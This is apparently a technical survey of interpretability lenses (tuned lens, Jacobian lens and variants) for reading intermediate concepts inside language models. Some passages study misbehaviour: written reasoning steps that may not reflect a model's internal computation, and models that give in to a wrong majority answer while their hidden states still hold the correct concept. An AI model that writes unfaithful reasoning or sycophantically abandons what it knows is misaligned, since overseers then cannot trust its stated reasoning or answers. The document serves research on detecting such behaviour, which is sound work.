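*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning steps that three models wrote down with the steps detectable inside them. For example, to answer "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", a model may first recall the intermediate concept, Justin Bieber, or it may go straight to the answer and mention him only when asked to write out its reasoning.

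Hong and colleagues' main detector was a linear probe. They trained it on one-step questions, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is, to predict the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the end of the person's name. Their second detector, the tuned lens, needs no labelled questions. They applied it at the end of the name in the question and in the first written step. They counted the intermediate concept as present if its first token ranked in the lens's top 100 at any layer, at either position.

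Little would pass a strict threshold with this lens, because at the end of a name, "Justin" competes with every token that could plausibly come next, such as a question mark or "is".

But a loose threshold can also count a concept as detected for other reasons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each intermediate concept has 64 chances to be detected across the two positions. If its rank in the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens were random each time, it would reach the top 100 at least once for about 5% of questions. Common first tokens such as "The" or "New" would pass much more often, because early readings favour common words. At the second position, the model is also about to write the intermediate concept ("The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber"), so the lens may be detecting the words it is about to write. A detection therefore shows at most that some trace of the name is extractable.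 Counting how often the lens "detects" the spouse from a different question would show how many detections are false alarms.

The two detectors agreed on 86% to 92% of questions, depending on the model. High agreement was easy to reach, as Hong and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the probe found the intermediate concept in only 11% to 21% of cases. A detector that always returned "absent" would have agreed with the probe 79% to 89% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, where the probe found the concept in about 11% of cases and the two detectors disagreed on 8%, the lens may have confirmed as few as a third of the probe's detections.

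The choice of detector also changed which model looked most faithful. Hong and colleagues score how well the written steps match the detected ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Qwen3-8B had the highest score of the three models with the probe (0.511) but the lowest with the tuned lens (0.390). Scores rose by both measures after further training that rewarded agreement between the written steps and the probe's labels, though the best training method sometimes depended on the measure.

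### Models that reason in hidden vectors

CODI is an experimental method that trains a model to pass itself a short series of hidden vectors before answering, instead of writing out its intermediate steps. This saves time but leaves nothing for a person to read. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* studied a version with six such vectors on three-step arithmetic problems. Direct decoding showed intermediate results in the vectors, and patching then located the two intermediate values in the third and fifth. Swapping in a vector from a problem with the same intermediate value did no harm, while a vector from a problem with a different value changed the answer as expected.

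In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI on problems that apply a polynomial repeatedly. They also found intermediate values, using direct decoding together with probes and patching. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that models of this kind can often reach the same answer without their hidden vectors, which is why such checks matter.

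A blog post, *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, tried the tuned lens on the same version of CODI. In its main example, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. Direct decoding of the vectors showed 8 and 16, the correct intermediate values. A tuned lens trained on 500 school mathematics problems also showed 10, which the post gives as the final answer, although the correct answer is 24. If the model itself answered 10, the tuned lens showed the model's mistaken output while direct decoding showed only the steps, a difference that the tuned lens's training target would encourage. If not, it is unclear what the 10 means. The example is weak evidence either way because it covers only one problem.

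In a result resembling the one for images, lenses trained on the six hidden vectors did worse than the lens trained on text, and mostly mirrored the final layer. The model writes no word at these steps, so the final distribution there may again be a poor training target. According to a follow-up, *Latent Reasoning Sprint 2*, the lens trained on the vectors also failed on ordinary hidden states.

### When tuning helps

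The table collects these results, along with what each task counted as success.

| Task | Direct decoding | Tuned lens | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography at Qwen's last layer (Billa) | 0.2% | 57.6% | Right answer ranks first |
| Steering layer in Gemma (Billa) | Best or nearly best in 4 of 5 families | Best in 1 of 5 families | Effect on the output |
| Image patches, four combinations (Krojer and colleagues) | 7.1%, 7.2%, 10.8%, 34.3% | 8.9%, 6.4%, 7.4%, 25.2% | A top-five word relates to the image |
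| Agreement between models (*Surrogate Fidelity*) | Rises in later layers | Little visible difference | Correlation between models |
| Middle steps of two-step questions (Hong and colleagues) | – | 86% to 92% | Agreement with a linear probe |
| One problem in CODI (*Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*) | 8 and 16 | Also 10 | Values that appear |

Tuning seems to help when the goal is to find out what the model will eventually output and the lens reads positions where that output is a real prediction. Gemma's middle layers on geography meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the tuned lens as designed mainly to show what a model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing. For image patches and steps inside a chain of reasoning, the useful content may never appear in the output at that position, so matching the output more closely can make the reading worse. Steering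 has a separate problem, because the translator describes a conversion that the intervention doesn't go through.

Even for questions about the eventual output, the choice of lens can distort a comparison. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) studies depth in protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words, by comparing each layer's decoded distribution with the final one. It uses tuned lenses for protein sequences and direct decoding for protein structure. If the sequence readings approach the final output at an earlier layer than the structure readings, the difference may come from the lenses.

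The two-step questions would allow a sharper comparison, because the intermediate concept and the answer are known. Researchers could run both lenses at the position where a model is about to answer without writing out its steps, and count how often "Justin" or his mother's name ranks first at each layer. If tuning only corrected the encoding, it should make "Justin" easier to see in the layers that hold it. If the translators were computing the second step, the tuned lens would show his mother's name at those layers instead.

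## July to November 2026: the Jacobian lens and the charge of skipping ahead

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose measurements support the old objection to the tuned lens. They compared lenses on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate concept and found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. They consider it less useful than even direct decoding for inspecting a model's computation.

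Gurnee and colleagues' own tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies each layer's hidden state by a matrix for that layer before applying the model's output step. They calculate the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output.

### From a small change to a matrix

A very slight change to the hidden state at one position in a text passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at that position. Attention also carries the change forward, so it shifts the final hidden states at later positions too. If the change is small enough, each shift is proportional to it, and the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, gives the proportions.

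A Jacobian from a single text mixes the general effect of a concept with its particular use in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average:

J_l = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t) ]

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble a model's training text. The result is one d × d matrix per layer. They interpret a reading as a list of words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts.

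All three lenses fit one formula,

reading = LayerNorm[M h_l + c] W_U

followed by softmax, and differ in the matrix M and the constant vector c:

| Lens | M | c | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix | 0 | None needed |
| Tuned lens | A_l | b_l | Training to match the final distribution |
| J-lens | J_l | 0 | Average derivatives of the model |

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the J-lens and direct decoding give the same readout at the last layer, because J_l is the identity there. The J-lens has no constant vector of its own, so it lacks the part of the tuned lens that most easily learns word frequencies.

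For each sequence, computing J_l takes one backward pass for each of the d numbers in the final hidden state. With d = 4,096 and 1,000 sequences, this comes to about 4.1 million passes over short texts, which software can run in batches. Far fewer sequences may be enough, since a J-lens computed from only ten already did better than the other two lenses on Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

### Why a derivative might not skip ahead

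Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective "correlational rather than causal". Training rewards a translator for using anything in the hidden state that correlates with an output, whether or not the later layers use it. In the "plasma" example, the translator could use a hint in the sentence structure that a copied word is coming. A Jacobian gives such a hint weight only if changing it changes the final hidden state.

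However, a readout based on causal effects can skip ahead too. If the later layers convert Italy into Rome, strengthening "Italy" in the hidden state makes the model more likely to output "Rome". Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians to get their map from countries to capitals, but they used only examples of that relation. Gurnee and colleagues average over ordinary text, where mentioning a country rarely leads to naming its capital.

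Suppose the later layers move a country's entry to its capital in one text out of 50 and leave it alone in the other 49. On average, adding 1 to the "Italy" entry then adds 0.98 to "Italy" and 0.02 to "Rome" in the final hidden state. In the earlier four-word example, where the hidden state had a 4 for "Italy" and zeros elsewhere, this J-lens gives "Italy" 94% and "Rome" 2%. If the average covered only questions about capitals, the lens would give "Rome" 95%, as the translator did.

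Like the J-lens, the tuned lens uses the same matrix for every text, but its training rewards it for raising the score of every capital city when the hidden state indicates a question about capitals. The J-lens would raise those scores only if strengthening that indication also raised them in ordinary text, where the later layers usually have no country to convert into its capital.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, gives another reason. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger further computation. Suppose a later layer writes a 4 for "Rome" when the "Italy" entry is above 2, and writes nothing otherwise. If the entry is always either 0 or 4, a tiny change never crosses the threshold, so the derivative is zero. A regression line through these two cases has a slope of 1, so it includes the full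 conversion from "Italy" to "Rome".

The difference between causal and correlational lenses depends partly on how far real hidden states are from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if hidden states were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best-fitting linear map. Suppose the "Italy" entry in the threshold example followed a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 2, the same as for equally common values of 0 and 4. Some values would then lie right at the threshold, where the derivative is enormous, and the average derivative and the regression slope would both be 0.80. The values for a concept that is either present or absent, however, are very far from Gaussian.

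The equality also assumes that the final hidden state depends only on the hidden state the lens reads, but in a real model it depends on other positions too. A regression can pick up their influence through correlation, while a derivative holds them fixed, so the two would differ somewhat even for Gaussian hidden states. The result concerns regression onto the final hidden state, which is Yom Din and colleagues' method. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead, so its slope may differ.

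### Mars, red and the missing middle step

Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. In one appendix they show each lens's top word at every layer for six prompts, which they chose to illustrate the faults of the logit lens and the tuned lens.

One prompt requires a planet's colour, with Mars as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. Direct decoding also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some readings.

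The other prompts gave similar results. When Sonnet 4.5 read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens showed a series of related concepts, while the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens showed whitespace.

These readings have two possible explanations. The layer may already identify Mars, and the translator may convert the planet into its colour, as in the Italy and Rome example. Or the layer may show only that the answer will be a colour, and "red" may be the translator's best guess. Gurnee and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that the tuned lens infers what kind of word is coming and then reports the most likely word of that kind. Changing the planet to Neptune could distinguish the two. If the reading at layer 38 changed to "blue", the translator would be using the planet.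 If it stayed at "red", the first reading would have been a correct guess. Either way, a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model had worked out the answer by layer 38, but the lens would be doing the later layers' computation only in the first case.

### Six tasks with known intermediate concepts

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts:

- multihop: questions that take two or more steps
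- multilingual: prompts in languages other than English
- order of operations: arithmetic with an intermediate result
- poetry: couplets, where the concept is a rhyme planned in advance
- association: passages that evoke a concept without naming it
- typo: misspelled words, where the concept is the correct spelling

In each case they knew the intermediate concept, a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. They applied the lenses at one chosen position and counted the concept as recovered at k if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for many values of k into one score, which is 1 if in every case the lens ranks the concept first in at least one layer.

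The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over direct decoding was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the lenses read the hidden state at a full stop or a line break, where the next word has little to do with the concept.

The score measures whether the intermediate concept ever appears, not whether the answer appears too soon, so a lens can show "red" too early and still get a full score if it shows "Mars" at some other layer. The same paper also tests a "template lens", which, for each of about 12,700 words, averages the hidden states from passages that lead up to the word, subtracts the overall average and rescales the result by the inverse covariance. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a linear predictor of the output, like the tuned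 lens, and observed that it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. Yet it recovered slightly more intermediate concepts than the J-lens on the multihop set.

The template lens showed the same fault as the tuned lens, even though it was fitted by a different procedure. Skipping ahead is therefore more likely to come from fitting to the output than from some accident of the tuned lens's training.

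### The tuned lens in the first third of the model

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another, which bears on whether early layers guess common words. Up to about layer 33 of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the difference between its readings and those of direct decoding came from the constant vector. When they removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two sets of readings fell almost to zero.

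They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. If so, its early readings are much the same for every text, and the top-ranked words come from the lens itself. Gupta and colleagues may have been seeing this effect when they counted common words at the first layer of their four models.

The conclusion goes slightly beyond the measurement, because a matrix close to the identity still passes the hidden state on. The text has little effect on the reading only if the constant is large enough to outweigh the hidden state, which could be tested by measuring how much early readings vary between texts. Incomplete training could also leave a matrix near the identity, since training usually starts it there.

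### Each lens wins on its own measure

When Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement with the model's next-word distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens predicted it best at every depth, while the J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even direct decoding through most of the network. They regard this as a feature of the J-lens, because they did not design it to anticipate the output.

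They also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens associates with an intermediate concept. In one test, they removed the direction from the hidden state and measured how much the output changed. In the other, they swapped the directions for two concepts, so that an activation that had pointed to one now pointed to the other, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

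| Measure | J-lens | Direct decoding | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final distribution | Worst through most layers | Between the two through most layers | Best at every layer |
| Intermediate concepts recovered | Best on all six tasks | Second overall | Last overall |
| Effect of removing the concept (multihop) | About twice that of the others | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens |
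| Answers changed by a swap | Most | Substantially fewer | Substantially fewer |

The tuned lens automatically wins on agreement with the output because it is trained to maximise that agreement. The removal test favours the J-lens for a similar reason. The J-lens consists of average effects on the model's final layers, so its directions should have large effects on the output. The swap test requires more than a large effect, because the answer has to change to the one that the new concept implies.

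Even this test works much better for some kinds of knowledge than others. In a related experiment, J-lens swaps between countries produced the implied answer, such as the new country's capital, in 42 of 48 cases. Swaps between numbers produced it in none of 48 cases, although the intended answer often appeared when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap.

According to Barez and colleagues, the J-lens describes how a hidden state influences the output instead of estimating the next word. They say it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth and noisy before that. It has only one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens appears as a fragment. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens showed "phot" where the intermediate concept was photosynthesis.

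### A failed replication on GPT-2

A later test on GPT-2 seemed to contradict the paper. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next word on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than direct decoding at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers, while direct decoding's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, with a median rank of 220 compared with 221.

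Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens does worst on this measure. The test did not look for intermediate concepts, so it provides little evidence for or against their main claim. Direct decoding also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for another lens to correct.

Another result from the test is harder to dismiss. The J-lens did much worse than direct decoding on words further ahead, even though it averages effects on later positions and so might be expected to do well on them. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave the words one to five positions further on a log-probability about 8 to 9 nats lower than direct decoding did, making them thousands of times less probable. Still, the exact word three places ahead is often something like "the" or a comma, and a lens that lists related concepts will give such words little probability.

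In another variant, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix let it beat direct decoding on next-word rank at 7 of the 11 layers. But only nine different words came first across the 60 prompts, all of them fillers such as commas. A lens can therefore score well on this measure by favouring common words regardless of the text. The final step that all the lenses share contributes to this bias, because the scores from its constant term correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of word frequency.

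The first J-lens was a rough version built from 30 sequences. Using 150 made almost no difference. Excluding the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but direct decoding still did better at every layer. So the result probably isn't due to the small sample alone.

### The outside review

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-lens finds intermediate concepts better than direct decoding does. The reviewer and two colleagues tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens computed from 25 sequences. They had to write new prompts suited to the model, and scored the readings by average reciprocal rank.

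They reproduced the multilingual and typo results. They also counted association as a success despite low scores, because each prompt allowed only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than other words. They failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, which the reviewer thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

The multihop result is the most relevant to skipping ahead. At first, swapping the intermediate concept seemed to work, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. Changing the direction for "France" would then partly change the one for "Paris", so the swap would not show that the model first finds the country and then uses it to find the capital.

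Gurnee and colleagues had run this comparison on Sonnet 4.5 with the opposite result. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer significantly more often than swapping the answer itself. The reviewer takes this as strong evidence that these layers hold the intermediate concept and not just a general association with the answer. The case against the tuned lens needs this kind of evidence, because if the layers depend on "Mars" more than on "red", a lens that shows "red" there is ahead of the model. Both swaps used J-lens directions, however, so the comparison depends on how well those directions represent the answers.

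The reviewer also attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over direct decoding to its counting of effects at later positions. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that count effects only at the current position, and these did only slightly better than direct decoding on the six tasks. The reviewer adds that Gurnee and colleagues found the single-position version clearly better in the late middle layers when they read its output by eye. The scores may not reflect this because a concept can still count as recovered in a later layer, where direct decoding works.

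Unlike the J-lens, the tuned lens uses a trained matrix and targets only the output at the current position. At a full stop in an association prompt, even a perfect reading of the next-word distribution would miss the concept. The target can't explain the whole gap between the two lenses, because the single-position J-lens has a similarly narrow target and still did slightly better than direct decoding, while the tuned lens did worse. Training a tuned lens on the outputs at later positions would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of target and how much from training, but nobody in these studies did so.

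Qwen's results do not settle the matter either, because the reviewer's baselines did not include a tuned lens.

### Comparisons on other models

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used Gurnee and colleagues' six tasks and included a tuned lens in the comparison. On Pythia 2.8B, a transformer that Belrose and colleagues' original lenses also covered, the J-lens beat both other lenses on all six. This repeats the Anthropic result on an open model with the full 1,000 sequences.

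The ranking changed on Mamba-2, a model that carries information between positions in a recurrent state instead of using attention. On multihop questions, the J-lens scored 0.475, the tuned lens 0.441 and direct decoding 0.379. On multilingual prompts, the tuned lens and direct decoding both scored about 0.45, and the J-lens about 0.36. On Nemotron-3.5, which combines attention with recurrent layers, the J-lens beat direct decoding on only one task.

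The tuned lens does not always hide intermediate concepts. On Mamba-2's multihop questions, it recovered more of them than direct decoding, which suggests that correcting the encoding helped more than the pull towards the output hurt. Mamba-2 also holds information in a recurrent state, outside the residual stream. A J-lens fitted to that state scored higher than all three residual-stream lenses on every task, reaching 0.557 on multihop.

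In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the J-lens with direct decoding on a different problem and registered their main tests in advance. A model completed statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", then saw several scripted speakers agree on a wrong answer. When the model gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether its hidden state still contained the intermediate concept, such as Spain, which nobody had mentioned. The table shows how often that concept ranked in the top 100 words, minus the same rate for an unrelated concept, averaged over the chosen layers.

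| Model | J-lens | Direct decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens score was only 0.03. Ni and Zou chose the layers for Qwen3.6-27B partly because the J-lens had beaten direct decoding there on separate development questions, so that row tests whether an existing advantage carried over. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at direct decoding. On Gemma, the two lenses scored almost the same (0.82 and 0.78) when the model answered alone, and a gap appeared only when it gave in.

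The J-lens's advantage also depends on the top-100 cutoff. When Ni and Zou looked at the whole ranking instead, direct decoding placed the concept above the unrelated one about as clearly as the J-lens did in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more clearly in Gemma. Both lenses could extract the information, but the J-lens ranked it high enough for a person reading a list of top words to notice. This is useful in practice, but it is a smaller advantage than the table suggests.

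The J-lens can also miss what a model uses. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied when Llama 3.1 8B accepts a value shown to it in an arithmetic problem. It split the hidden state into a part built from a limited number of J-lens directions and a remainder, then swapped each part between runs that accepted the value and runs that did not. Swapping the J-lens part left the acceptance rate at about 0.45 to 0.47, while swapping the remainder reduced it to zero, the full effect. This held for 5 to 200 directions.

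One possible reason is the threshold problem described earlier. If later layers respond to a feature only through a sharp nonlinear step, its average derivative may be close to zero even though the model depends on it. The same property that can keep the J-lens from showing "Rome" too early can also make it miss something the model uses.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of a model. Yan and colleagues attribute this to nonlinearity and to departures from a Gaussian distribution, and find that both have larger effects in layers further from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack such content or hold it in a form that the average Jacobian cannot read.

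Results from the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens, support the second possibility. In the backward pass that computes the derivatives, the R-lens treats certain quantities as fixed, including the factor by which normalisation divides and part of each nonlinear function. This keeps errors from building up over many layers. For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the word "Jordan" from layer 4, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 20. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, and its lead grew with model size.

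An early "basketball" raises the same question as an early "red", because the layer may represent only the athlete and not yet his sport. Linear probes could tell ten famous athletes apart at even earlier layers, but a model can identify Jordan without having looked up his sport. Interventions on two-step questions give the R-lens better support. On nearly all the models, removing its directions for the intermediate concepts lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens's directions did, so the models seem to use the information in the R-lens's directions. But the R-lens's matrix is calculated with parts of the computation held fixed, so it no longer gives the effect of an actual small change. The R-lens therefore loses some of the simple causal definition that distinguished the J-lens.

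In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described another version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They noticed that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average, so they group similar hidden states at each layer, compute a separate Jacobian for each group and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out words that appear without good reason. The result is still a single matrix per layer. They report that it brings up intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

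The learned weights and the filter bring back the problem that the J-lens was meant to avoid, because someone has to decide which readings are poor and which words are spurious. If researchers trained the weights to bring up known intermediate concepts, training would reward the lens for showing "Italy" even at a layer where the model had already reached "Rome", which is the reverse of the tuned lens's fault. The danger is smaller than with a translator, because weights on a limited number of Jacobians have far less freedom than a trained matrix. Researchers could check whether the improvement is general by testing the lens on kinds of intermediate concept not used to fit it.

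The original J-lens also involved such choices. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Yan and colleagues improved the readings by using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives. Both choices base the lens's design on how the readings look or how well they perform on a task, though neither trains the lens to match an output.

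### Readers that write sentences

Natural language autoencoders rely on training much more than any of these lenses. One model learns to describe a hidden state in ordinary text, and another learns to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. The description can express relations that a list of single words cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that training the two models together may lead the describer to invent details that help the reconstruction. They compared the method with the J-lens by giving each to an automated investigator that judged 18 claims about what a Claude model was thinking in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well on four transcripts and worse on two, scoring 6.0 against 9.9 out of 10 on one where the model unexpectedly answered an English message in Russian. One of the claims about that transcript was that the model took the user to be Russian before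 the first cultural clue, the word "vodka". The autoencoder's descriptions supported this claim, but the J-lens showed no words connected with Russia that early. The correct answers came from an earlier study that had used autoencoders, so the scores can't show whether the J-lens missed something in the hidden state or the autoencoder added it.
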